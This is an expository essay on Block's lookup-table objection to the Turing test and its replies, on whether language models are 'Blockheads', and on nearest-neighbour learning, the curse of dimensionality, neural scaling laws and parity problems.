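McDermott objects that a machine with such tricks is no longer just a table. Suppose the judge mentions a name and later asks the machine to repeat it. A pure table needs a separate copy of the rest of the conversation for every name the judge might give. A program that saves the name and inserts it when asked needs only one copy. This saves an enormous amount of space, but it relies on a general rule that works even for names no programmer thought of. The table is also so large that a handful of such rules would barely shrink it. McDermott thinks that reducing it to a practical size would require serious research on how language and knowledge work.

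### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

Block's argument requires only that the table be logically possible. He is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if something could fit it without being intelligent, even in a universe with different physics. He adds that if matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a human head.

This is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence as the capacity for sensible conversation, but Turing explicitly declined to define thinking. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, read Turing as claiming only that in the actual world, a machine that does well in the test thinks. On that reading, a table that can't exist in the actual world is not a counterexample.

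In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts Block's conceptual point but uses the size of the table to defend the test. He borrows an idea from theoretical computer science, that a questioner can verify a claim by asking unpredictable questions and checking the answers, with only a tiny chance of being fooled. A long conversation can show in this way that a machine isn't reciting. If the whole table can't fit in the universe, a reciting machine can hold only a minute fraction of the replies it might need, and the judge will almost certainly say something it has no reply to.

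Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out how long the conversation has to be. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, equivalent to one choice among 32 equally likely options. Each second of talk then multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. If each conversation took up one atom, storing every possible 16-second conversation would use all the atoms in the universe.

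Shieber's assumptions are much more generous. He allows one bit of storage per conversation and fits one bit into every Planck volume, a cube about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres across. Filling the universe with storage at that density would be enough for a test of at most about 37 seconds. If the universe were ten times older, and therefore ten times wider, the limit would rise by only 0.6 seconds.

But a machine that size would take billions of years to fetch some of its replies, because signals can't travel faster than light. This delay lowers the limit to about 27 seconds of conversation, however large the universe is. With a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine with a radius of one mile could converse for less than 6 seconds. Shieber concludes that no test this short deserves to be called a Turing test.

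The same reasoning applies to simpler tasks. A table of the sums of all pairs of 50-digit numbers would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries. If a machine reliably adds randomly chosen pairs, it must be using some method of addition.

Block had considered a related proposal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which adds to the definition a condition that the machine give its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that this condition concerns what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adds it has already accepted psychologism. He also thinks the condition is hard to state, because some version of the table might meet it if the machine only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, and people might fail it if it rules out the explosion altogether.

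Shieber shows that the test can provide evidence about how a machine works internally. This is compatible with psychologism. Even if intelligence depends on how a machine produces its replies, a long and unpredictable conversation is still excellent evidence that it isn't producing them by exact lookup. Shieber claims only that Block's argument against the test fails, not that the test is sufficient for intelligence.

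The calculation applies only to machines that need a separate entry for each conversation. A program that treats many different remarks as similar needs far fewer entries, so the number of atoms and the speed of light don't rule it out.

### Two attempts to overturn the verdict

McDermott denies that the table is obviously unintelligent. He imagines that cognitive scientists one day write an ordinary program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, and that this program is intelligent. Software engineers often speed up programs by computing some results in advance. Here, a compiler, which translates and rearranges programs, could work out the model's reply to every possible first remark, then every possible second remark, and so on through the hour. The result would be Block's table, a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, reply with that". No step changes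 how the program behaves, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which it would stop being intelligent.

This route also needs no team of writers. McDermott thinks a table written by such a team shouldn't be allowed to take the test, because the judge would really be talking to the writers, with a delay.

The argument assumes, as McDermott acknowledges, that a computer model of a mind could be intelligent. He also doesn't fully resolve the difficulty that the compiler has to carry out the model's reasoning about a remark to find out how the model would react to it. All the thinking may therefore be over by the time the table is finished, and the machine that consults the table may only replay the results. The lack of a clear stopping point doesn't settle the matter either, since a man can go bald one hair at a time without any particular hair making the difference.

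In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami agrees that the machine is unintelligent but disputes the reason. On this view, the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its processes, so the example supports a form of behaviourism.

The machine can't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished their work, although Block points out that an intelligent castaway couldn't either. If a judge restarts the tree-searching machine and types the same remarks, it gives the same replies. McDermott has to forbid judges from comparing notes because they might discover this.

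If such oddities are what count, a better test of behaviour could expose a lookup table without anyone looking inside. That seems right for a table that covers one hour of typed conversation, but it is much less clear for Block's robot, whose table would cover everything it could ever see or hear, including repeated questions.

### Language models as Blockheads

Philosophers now often call Block's machine "Blockhead". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) suggests treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis for language models, the default explanation that evidence has to overturn. The paper gives several reasons to take this hypothesis seriously. The training text includes dialogues by hundreds of millions of people, and models sometimes reproduce long passages of this text word for word. Neural networks can also memorize millions of examples with randomly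 assigned labels, where there is no rule to learn. If a model's training text contained the questions in a test, its score may reflect only memorized answers.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that how a system passes a Turing test is irrelevant to judging it intelligent, because judges respond only to output, as people do with one another. This fairly describes how people make such judgments. But Block asks what the output is evidence of, and Jones's chess shows that the answer can change when we learn how someone produced it.

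Millière and Buckner believe that language models are more than Blockheads, because they can flexibly blend patterns from their training text into new output. How far they do this by learning general rules is an empirical question. But if "Blockhead" means an exact lookup table, simple counting is enough to show that a language model isn't one. Block's programmers foresaw every exchange and wrote a reply for it, whereas a language model's training text wasn't written to answer its users and covers almost none of what they might type.

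Google's PaLM 2, which Millière and Buckner mention, was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. If each token in a prompt had just ten sensible choices, there would be 10²⁰ possible 20-token prompts, or about 28 million for every token in the training text. Most prompts longer than a sentence or two are therefore new to the model, and an exact lookup table would have no reply to them.

A language model must therefore have some way of relating new text to the text it trained on. In that respect it is more like a nearest-neighbour method than like Block's machine, though it may be very different from both. It also differs from Block's machine in that no programmer wrote its particular replies. Block's complaint about elementary processing could still apply, depending on what the network learned to treat as similar and how it combines what it has stored.

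## How a nearest-neighbour learner improves with more data

A nearest-neighbour method is about the simplest learner that can respond to inputs it has never seen. With unlimited data, it does as well as any method could. But the amount of data it needs grows very quickly with the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and a couple of dozen directions can make good performance unattainable.

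### With unlimited data

Suppose a program has to predict from floor area alone whether a house will sell within a month, and 90% of houses of a certain size do. The best possible program predicts a sale for that size and is wrong 10% of the time. This unavoidable error, averaged over all sizes, is the Bayes error. More sales records can't reduce it, because it comes from factors other than floor area.

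Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, proved that with unlimited data, copying the single nearest neighbour gives at most twice the Bayes error. With enough data, the nearest stored house is almost exactly the same size as the new one, so it also had a 90% chance of selling within a month. The copied answer is wrong if one of the two houses sells in time and the other doesn't, which has a probability of

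0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

In general, if the best possible program is wrong with probability e, copying the nearest neighbour is wrong with probability 2e(1 − e), which is never more than 2e. Cover and Hart remark that, in this sense, the nearest neighbour contains half the information in an infinite data set. The argument assumes that houses of similar size have similar chances of selling quickly, but the program needs no information about why houses sell.

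A vote among several neighbours is more accurate because one unusual sale can't decide the answer. In the same example, the error with unlimited data is 12.2% for three neighbours and 10.7% for five. Some gap remains for any fixed number of neighbours, k, but Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, showed how to choose nearest-neighbour weights so that it disappears. According to *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates* (1994), it is enough for k to keep growing while the fraction of stored examples used, k/n, shrinks to zero. The square root of n meets both conditions, giving 100 neighbours out of 10,000 examples and 1,000 out of a million. Using more neighbours averages out the noise, while using a smaller fraction of the examples keeps those neighbours close to the new case.

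When the answers are numbers, k has to grow with the data even to get the average right. A single neighbour's price includes whatever luck affected that one sale, and that luck remains no matter how close the neighbour is. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) notes that predicting numbers from one neighbour is therefore not consistent, meaning it doesn't converge to the right answer however much data it has.

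Stone's result holds for every distribution of the data, provided that numerical answers have a finite average size. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, recall that it "stunned" researchers in the field. Stone's result goes further than Skalse's lookup table because it applies even if no input ever recurs exactly.

Success with unlimited data is therefore a very weak sign of intelligence. Stone's theorem also covers histograms, which divide the inputs into cells and average the answers in each. Chollet's hash table is a histogram, and it would converge too if its slots narrowed at a suitable rate as the data grew.

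The theorem concerns only average error on the training distribution, so it guarantees little about rare cases such as the mansion. It also puts no limit on how much data is needed. Devroye and colleagues devote a chapter to slow convergence, including the known result that for any classification rule, some distribution makes the error approach its minimum as slowly as one likes. We therefore can't say how much data is enough without assuming something about the problem.

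### The price in examples

The usual assumption is that the right answer changes smoothly with the input. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) gives the standard calculation for kernel regression, which averages the stored answers within roughly a distance h of the new case. With n examples spread over d dimensions, the expected squared error, excluding unavoidable noise, has two parts.

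One part of the error is variance, which comes from averaging too few noisy answers. The region within distance h of the query has a volume proportional to hᵈ, so it contains about nhᵈ of the n examples, and the variance is proportional to 1/(nhᵈ).

The other part comes from bias, the error from using examples that aren't quite like the new case. If prices rise steadily with size, the larger houses in the region push the average up about as much as the smaller ones pull it down. What remains comes from the bend in the price curve and is proportional to h². Squaring it gives h⁴, so

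error = C₁/(nhᵈ) + C₂h⁴

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. A small h makes the first term large, and a large h does the same to the second. The best h keeps the two in balance, so 1/(nhᵈ) has to shrink at the same rate as h⁴. That makes h proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)) and the error proportional to

n^(−4/(4+d))

In one dimension, the error falls as n^(−4/5). To match the error that n₁ examples give in one dimension, the learner needs about n₁^((4+d)/5) examples in d dimensions. The table shows how many examples that is when 1,000 are enough in one dimension. The figures assume the constants are equal in every dimension, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

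| Dimensions | Error falls as n to the power | Examples needed for the same error | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | 1,000 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | −0.67 | 4,000 | 2.8 times |
| 6 | −0.40 | 1 million | 5.7 times |
| 11 | −0.27 | 1 billion | 13 times |
| 16 | −0.20 | 1 trillion | 32 times |

This is the curse of dimensionality, a phrase that Bengio and colleagues trace to the mathematician Richard Bellman. It arises because the nearest neighbours get farther away as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the data fill a cube evenly, and the program averages over the closest 1% of them. In one dimension, it needs an interval 1% as long as the whole range. In two dimensions, it needs a square with sides 10% as long, and in 16 dimensions a cube with sides 75% as long. An average over most of the range of every feature is little help in predicting one particular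 case.

Classification with a fixed k has the same problem. In the published version of their paper, Bengio and colleagues cite a result on how fast the error approaches the limit that Cover and Hart bounded. The gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions, so halving it in 16 dimensions takes 256 times as much data.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) gives the general rate as n^(−2s/(2s+d)), where s measures how smooth the target is. With s = 2, this is the rate in the table. With s = 1, for targets that may have sharp corners, it is n^(−2/(2+d)). These are minimax rates, which means that no method, including a neural network, can guarantee a better rate if it assumes only that the target has that smoothness. Some simple rules aren't smooth at all, such as parity, where changing any one bit of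 the input reverses the answer.

A learner can do better only if the target function has more structure than smoothness and the learner can use that structure. Novikov mentions one kind, functions built from simpler functions, as the reason deep networks can avoid the curse of dimensionality.

### Which dimensions count

The d in these formulas is the intrinsic dimension, not the number of measured values. For the photographs of a chair on a turntable, d is 1. If the photographer also varies the camera's height, d rises to 2 and the number of photographs rises from 1,000 to about 4,000. Varying the lamp's brightness as well raises the number to about 16,000.

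The program doesn't need to be given this structure. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) proves that when data lie on a smooth surface, the nearest-neighbour method improves with more data at the rate set by the surface's dimension. The method uses only distances between close neighbours, and over short distances the straight line between two photographs is nearly the same length as the path along the surface.

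The dimension can also differ from place to place. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* shows that the rate depends on the dimension around the new case, so a method can learn quickly in one region of the data and slowly in another. The procedure does not estimate this local dimension, as *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) points out.

This helps explain why nearest-neighbour methods can work on data with thousands of measured values. But the method needs more examples for every direction in which the data vary, whether or not that direction affects the answer. If the designer adds ten columns of random numbers to the house sales, on the same scale as the useful features, the intrinsic dimension rises by ten. In the table, going from 6 dimensions to 16 raises the number of examples needed from a million to a trillion. A learner that discovered the ten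 columns were irrelevant could ignore them and need only a million again. The plain nearest-neighbour rule can't do this, because its distance is fixed.

### Power laws from storage alone

The error of a nearest-neighbour method falls as a power of n, the number of training examples, which is the same form as the scaling laws for language models. *Learning Curve Theory*, by Marcus Hutter, derives a power law for a learner that memorizes. If the item of rank i has a probability proportional to 1/i^(1+α), the learner's error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)).

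When α = 0.1, rare items are important. After n examples, the learner has probably seen the items that occur more than about once in n draws, which are those up to a rank of roughly n^(1/1.1), or n^0.91. The chance that the next item falls beyond that rank is proportional to the rank raised to the power −0.1. The error therefore falls as n^(−0.091), and halving it takes about 2,000 times as many examples. When α = 1, the error falls as n^(−0.5), and halving it takes only four times as many.

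The two cases use the same learner and differ only in the frequencies of the items. The error approaches zero in both. If there are m items and all are equally common, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−n/m), rather than as a power law.

Hutter chose this model partly because standard theory gives the wrong exponents. The error of a model with a fixed number of parameters usually falls as n^(−1/2) or n^(−1), but the measured error of large networks often falls much more slowly. Hutter conjectures that any explanation of this requires data of unbounded complexity, so that there is always something left to learn. In the storage model, the endless list of rare items provides that complexity.

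Hutter notes that the same analysis nearly applies beyond exact lookup, when a fixed rule sorts similar inputs into cells in advance and the cells take the place of items. Chollet's hash table works this way, so its learning curve can also follow a power law. When the stored answers are noisy, the learner has to take an average or a majority vote, but the exponent for Zipf-like data stays the same unless the error from noise shrinks more slowly than the rest of the error.

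The model is a poor guide to actual exponents for text. According to *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025), the frequency of a word is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. This corresponds to α = 0 in Hutter's formula, which would give no improvement with more data, but the formula doesn't apply here because such frequencies would add up to more than 1 over an endless list. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model" but thinks it captures at least one true reason for the scaling laws.

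The mathematics also doesn't depend on what an "item" is. Novikov points out that a theory called the quantization model uses the same formula for a network that acquires separate skills, starting with those needed most often in the training text. An item could be the capital of one country, which is useful for very few questions, or a method of addition that works for any two numbers. In either case, many abrupt improvements add up to a smooth curve of total error. The same power law could therefore describe a growing store of facts or a growing set of general abilities.

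### Power laws from dimension

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, explain the scaling laws with geometry instead of frequencies. They suppose that a network maps its inputs onto a surface of intrinsic dimension d, keeping the features that matter for the task, and uses its parameters to divide this surface into small regions. Each region gets its own simple approximation to the right answer.

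To make the regions half as wide, the network needs 2ᵈ times as many of them, and so about 2ᵈ times as many parameters. If the approximation within each region is a flat plane, its error is proportional to the square of the width, and the squared error to the fourth power. With N parameters, the width is proportional to N^(−1/d), so the loss falls as

N^(−4/d)

This is faster than kernel regression's rate of n^(−4/(4+d)) because the theory assumes unlimited data, so there is no noise to average out and only the bias term remains.

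Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on problems whose dimension they could control. They created "teacher" networks with random parameters and between 2 and 19 inputs, then trained "student" networks of different sizes to imitate them. They estimated d from the distances between nearest neighbours in the students' internal descriptions of the inputs. The theory predicts that d equals 4/α, where α is the measured scaling exponent. The two values agreed closely, and they also agreed for a simple image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

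The formula fit language much less well. GPT-type models had an exponent of about 0.076, so 4/α was about 53, but the estimated dimension was at least 90. Sharma and Kaplan say that this is consistent with the theory, which strictly predicts only that the exponent is at least 4/d. However, halving the loss above its floor would take about 6 million times as many parameters if the exponent were exactly 4/90, compared with about 9,000 times as many at the measured exponent.

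In one experiment, Sharma and Kaplan showed that a network's loss can fall faster than the formula predicts. They built a teacher by adding together the outputs of three smaller teachers, each with its own three inputs. The combined problem had about nine dimensions, but the students' loss fell as if it had only three. Sharma and Kaplan had predicted this, reasoning that a network can learn each part separately and add the results. A nearest-neighbour method that compared all nine inputs at once would improve at the slower rate expected for nine dimensions.

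*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the geometric account to the amount of data. If D training examples lie on a surface of dimension d, the distance from a new case to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the network fits every training example exactly, and neither its answers nor the right ones change abruptly, its answer to the new case can't be far wrong when the nearest example is close. This argument applies to any smooth learner that reproduces its training data, not just neural networks.

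Bahri and colleagues distinguish this case, which they call resolution-limited, from a variance-limited one. In the variance-limited case, if the number of parameters stays fixed while the data grow without limit, the loss approaches its final value as 1/D whatever the task, so an exponent of 1 gives almost no information about the data or the network. The exponent depends on the data only in the resolution-limited case, when the other resource is plentiful enough not to limit performance.

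They also tested how changes to the data affected the exponent. Merging the categories of an image data set into broader ones didn't change it, but adding noise to the images had a strong effect. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels, as one would expect from the geometric account. But the predicted relation between the exponent and dimension was much less clear in their measurements on standard image data sets than in the teacher-student experiments. They also derived the same kinds of scaling law for kernel machines with a fixed measure of similarity, so these laws don't require feature learning.

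### An exponent predicted from text

By the mid-2020s, there were several explanations of neural scaling laws but little agreement on which applied to language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identified at least three explanations for the resolution-limited case alone. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) called it unclear how such theories carry over to large language models.

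Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) propose that more data helps a language model mainly by letting it use words from further back in the text. Their theory, presented in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, makes numerical predictions for real text.

Their argument starts from the fact that tokens far apart in a text are only weakly related. The strength of the relation falls with the distance t between them, as t^(−β). In a training text of P tokens, random fluctuations are of size P^(−1/2), so the model can detect the relation only where t^(−β) is larger than this. The greatest usable distance therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). Seeing further back makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty above its floor falls as t^(−γ). Putting the two together, the loss above the floor should fall as

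P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured β and γ for two collections of text and compared the predicted exponents with the learning curves of small models they trained from scratch. For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, β was 0.88 and γ was 0.325, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, β was 0.94 and γ was 0.265, which predicts 0.141. Both predictions matched the measured curves within the margins of error. Halving the loss above the floor would take about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and about 140 times as much for WikiText.

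This is stronger evidence than fitting a curve afterwards, because the theory has no adjustable exponent. However, the researchers couldn't get γ by counting words, since long contexts don't recur often enough. They estimated it from the losses of trained models, so the prediction isn't entirely independent of the networks it describes, but different kinds of model gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The tests also covered contexts of only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000.

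The theory assumes that once a model can detect a relation at some distance, it quickly learns to use all the context up to that distance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for kernel methods, shallow networks and programs that count word sequences, because each extra token of context adds dimensions and these methods would suffer from the curse of dimensionality. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from simple artificial grammars that kernel methods and shallow networks failed to learn. If they are right, a learner that relies on a fixed similarity between whole passages would have a much smaller exponent on the same text.

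### What a scaling curve can reveal

Novikov argues that a learning curve mainly reflects the frequencies of the situations a learner meets and reveals little about the learner. Uneven frequencies can produce a power law, as in Hutter's model. So can averaging over many learners that each improve exponentially at different speeds, or gradient descent when some components of the error shrink much faster than others. Novikov considers it practically impossible to tell from a measured curve which of these produced it.

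The shape of a single loss curve seems enough to forecast the loss at somewhat larger scale, but not to show whether the system is storing cases, dividing a surface more finely or learning general rules. The forecast depends on the mechanism still working at that scale. Cagnetta and colleagues, for instance, expect their curves to bend when the usable distance reaches the longest context the model accepts.

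Exponents are more informative when researchers compare learners on the same data. In the problem with three separate parts, the student networks' exponent was too large for a method that treated the nine inputs as a single nine-dimensional space. This is evidence against the networks being local learners with a fixed distance over all the inputs. It doesn't show that they would be right about inputs far outside their training range, because the researchers measured the loss on inputs from that range.

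The exponent also matters more than the limit for what anyone can build. Suppose two learners approach the same final error, the first with an exponent of 0.5 and the second with 0.05. To cut its remaining error above that limit to a tenth, the first needs 100 times as much data and the second needs 10²⁰ times as much. Even if the second learner starts with a tenth of the first's remaining error, it loses the lead once the data have grown by a factor of about 170.

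The exponent of a nearest-neighbour method's learning curve depends on the smoothness of the target and on the dimension of the data under the distance the designer chose. More examples move the method along this curve but don't make it steeper. A learner that finds a better measure of similarity can move to a steeper curve. For example, the learner that ignores ten irrelevant columns needs a million examples instead of a trillion.

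## Local and non-local generalization

A fixed measure of similarity can mislead a learner as well as slow it down. On some problems, the stored cases closest to a new one all have the wrong answer for it. The standard example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or an odd number of ones.

### Parity on a cube

The eight strings of three bits form the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two strings that differ in one bit. Changing one bit always changes the parity, so each corner has the opposite parity from its three neighbours.

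Suppose a nearest-neighbour program has stored every corner of the cube except 111, which is odd because it has an odd number of 1s. The closest stored corners, 011, 101 and 110, are all even, so the program answers "even" with k = 1 or k = 3. With k = 7, it counts four even corners and three odd ones and is still wrong. The cube looks the same from every corner, so the program gets the missing corner wrong whichever one it is.

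Weighting the corners by distance doesn't help. If a Gaussian kernel gives a corner one bit away the weight γ, it gives corners two and three bits away the weights γ² and γ³. The votes for the right answer minus the votes for the wrong one come to

3γ² − 3γ − γ³ = (1 − γ)³ − 1

This is negative for any γ between 0 and 1, and therefore for any width of the Gaussian.

More data can make the program worse. There are about a million strings of 20 bits. If the program stores a random 1% of them and copies the answer from the nearest one, it is right on about 70% of the strings it hasn't stored, because the nearest one usually differs in two bits and so has the same parity. If it stores 10%, there is usually a stored string one bit away, with the opposite parity, and accuracy on the remaining strings falls to about 12%.

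The nearest-neighbour method is a local learner, meaning its answer at a point depends mostly on nearby training examples under a fixed measure of similarity. Someone who counts the ones in a binary string generalizes non-locally, because they use the same rule for every string and can answer for strings that are nothing like any they have seen.

### How many Gaussians parity needs

A kernel machine has more freedom than a weighted vote, because training chooses the weight of each stored example and can make it negative. Bengio and colleagues proved in 2005 that this freedom helps little with parity. A machine that adds up Gaussians of equal width centred on corners of the d-dimensional cube, plus a constant, needs at least 2^(d−1) Gaussians, half as many as there are corners, to get the parity of every corner right.

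The proof first leaves out the constant and shows that every even corner then needs a positive weight and every odd corner a negative one. With one bit there are two corners, and the machine can give them different answers only if their weights have opposite signs. Adding a bit makes two copies of the smaller cube, and each corner has a partner of opposite parity in the other copy. At any point in the first copy, the partner's Gaussian equals the corner's own Gaussian multiplied by γ. So if an even corner has weight u and its odd partner has weight v, the machine behaves on the first copy like a smaller machine with weight u + γv at that corner, which has to be positive. On the second copy, the weight is v + γu, which has to be negative. Since γ is between 0 and 1, both conditions hold only if u is positive and v is negative.

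Including the constant b can reduce the number of Gaussians needed by up to half. Equal Gaussians on all the corners add up to the same total at every corner, so they can replace b. This changes every weight by the same amount, so an even corner and an odd corner that both had weight zero would end up with equal weights. The first part of the proof rules that out, so the corners without a Gaussian all have the same parity and make up at most half of the cube's corners.

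| Bits | Possible strings | Gaussians needed if they sit on corners | Gaussians that are enough if they can sit anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 21 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 537 million | 31 |

A kernel machine places its Gaussians on training examples, so to learn parity it must be trained on at least half of all possible strings. A lookup table that stored the even strings and returned "odd" for everything else would need the same number.

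The last column shows how much the placement of the Gaussians matters. Bengio and colleagues note that d + 1 Gaussians are enough if the designer or the training procedure can put them anywhere. One solution places them along the diagonal from the all-zeros corner to the all-ones corner. The distance from a given point on this diagonal to a corner depends only on the corner's number of ones, which determines its parity. The theorem also applies only to Gaussian-kernel machines that get every corner right.

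Bengio and colleagues think the difficulty extends beyond parity, which is an artificial problem. One example is a boundary between two classes that is shaped like a sine wave. If a straight line crosses the boundary 19 times, a Gaussian kernel machine needs at least 10 Gaussians to reproduce it. This minimum grows with the number of crossings, while the formula for the wave stays the same length.

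Bengio and colleagues argue that such functions can be learned without detailed knowledge of the task. Parity and the sine function both have very short programs in an ordinary programming language, so a learner that preferred short programs would need only a few examples of either. That preference isn't knowledge about parity. They don't propose building such a learner, because searching through programs is itself a hard problem.

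### Bengio and LeCun's case against local methods

In the mid-2000s, kernel machines were among the most popular learning methods, and many researchers thought that deep networks, which have many layers, were too hard to train. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) described kernel machines as "little more than souped-up template matchers" and concluded that such methods could not scale to the tasks AI requires.

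The main examples came from vision. If a capital U moves a few pixels sideways, it may overlap less with the original U than with an O in the original position, so a pixel-by-pixel distance puts it closer to the wrong letter. A template matcher therefore needs separate templates for different positions. If an image contains two small shapes that can each appear in 1,000 places, the matcher has a million combinations to store. A system that looks for each shape separately has only 2,000 possibilities to check.

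Bengio and LeCun also argued that a shallow circuit can need far more components than a deep one. A deep circuit can find the parity of a string of bits, meaning whether it has an odd or even number of 1s, by going through the string one bit at a time and flipping its answer whenever the bit is 1. A circuit with only two layers of basic logic gates has to list the patterns, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the string. Bengio and LeCun compare such two-layer circuits to lookup tables, and note that the largest table manufacturers could fit on a chip in 2006 had about 32 input bits. A kernel machine also has just two layers, one that compares the input with stored examples and one that adds up the results.

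Their experiments used photographs of 50 toys in five categories, such as trucks and four-legged animals, taken from many angles and under different lighting. Half of the toys were used for training and half for testing. They compared a support vector machine, a kind of kernel machine, with a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in an image. They also tried a hybrid, a support vector machine that compared images using the features the network had learned.

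| Test images | Gaussian kernel machine on pixels | Convolutional network | Gaussian kernel machine on the network's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred toys on plain backgrounds | 11.6% wrong | 6.0% wrong | 5.9% wrong |
| Shifted toys on cluttered backgrounds | 43.3% wrong | 7.2% wrong | 5.9% wrong |

In the cluttered images, most pixels belonged to the background, so two images could have a small pixel distance without showing similar toys. The kernel machine had no way to learn which pixels to ignore. The hybrid had the lowest error in both tests, although it also ended with the same sort of template matching. This suggests that the kernel machine's errors came from the pixel distance and not from comparing new cases with stored ones.

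Their results on handwritten digits support this reading. A nearest-neighbour method with a carefully designed way of comparing shapes got 0.63% of the digits wrong, while the best convolutional networks got about 0.4% wrong. Bengio and LeCun objected that such methods would require people to design a new measure of similarity for every task.

The comparison wasn't purely between learning and storage, because the convolutional network's designers had built in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in an image. The test toys were new, but they came from the same five categories as the training toys and were photographed with the same set-up. Deep networks later overtook kernel machines in practice, so Bengio and LeCun were right about which method would scale better. That doesn't show how far outside its training distribution a deep network can generalize.

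### Parities that networks can learn

Researchers have since used parity to measure what feature learning adds. In the usual version, only k of the n bits matter, and the learner isn't told which. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a light bulb with n switches, of which only k are connected. Flipping any connected switch always toggles the bulb. The learner sees random settings of the switches and the resulting state of the bulb, and has to work out which switches are connected.

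With 50 switches and 3 connected, there are 19,600 possible sets. Each observation rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so around 15 to 20 observations contain enough information to identify the right one. But with n switches and k connected, the number of examples needed by any kernel chosen in advance grows at least in proportion to nᵏ. Doubling the number of switches multiplies that minimum by 8 when k = 3 and by 1,024 when k = 10. Making the kernel machine larger or training it for longer doesn't change this.

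Ordinary networks can solve small versions of the problem. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on strings of up to 30 bits with up to 4 relevant ones. With a suitable step size, every kind reached perfect accuracy in at least a fifth of the runs. Accuracy typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. The researchers showed that the relevant bits had a slightly larger effect on the gradient from the start and that training gradually amplified the difference, so training wasn't just a random search.

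In these runs, the networks saw new examples at every step, and the number of steps also grew roughly as a power of n that increased with k, so the networks didn't save much data. Their advantage was that a very small network could learn to represent whichever parity it was trained on, while no fixed kernel of similar size can represent all of them well. Edelman and colleagues found that networks can save data too, if they are wide enough and each unit starts out connected to only a few bits. Some units then happen to start with many of the right bits and need fewer examples to find the rest.

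The gap is much larger when the training data contain hints. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) used strings of 1s and −1s, and the answer was the product of the relevant bits. Half of the strings were random. In the other half, the relevant bits were either all 1 or all −1. With an odd number of relevant bits, each of them matches the answer in 75% of all examples, while an irrelevant bit matches it in 50%. Daniely and Malach proved that, because of this difference, some units approximately compute the sum of the relevant bits after the first step of gradient descent. In later steps, the network learns to turn this sum into the parity.

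A kernel machine with a fixed kernel gets the same hints but can't use them to change its features. With N features and a limit of B on the size of the weights, there is always some set of k relevant bits for which its loss is at least

1/2 − √N·B / (√2·2ᵏ)

Each extra relevant bit halves the last term, so N or B must grow exponentially to compensate. The number of units in the network only needs to grow as a fixed power of k, apart from a logarithmic factor. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) reports a similar gap when the hint is a slight bias in the bits.

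These results concern families of parities, not any particular one. A designer who already knows which bits matter can easily write a kernel that compares only their parity, so *Quantifying the Benefit* requires the kernel to be chosen before anyone knows which parity the learner will face. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2023) extends the analysis beyond parity to problems such as sorting points into clusters. It guarantees that a network will do nearly as well as the best one built from the features that the early gradients point to.

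### Parities that networks can't learn

Gradient descent also fails when there are many relevant bits and no hints. The forum post *The subset parity learning problem* explains why. If two parities differ in even one relevant bit, their answers agree on exactly half of all strings. A network that has found all but one of the relevant bits is therefore no more accurate than one that is guessing, so training cannot proceed by small improvements. If the relevant bits are a random selection from a long string, the gradient contains so little information about them that random variation in the training examples obscures it. A network of practical size has almost no chance of reaching even 51% accuracy.

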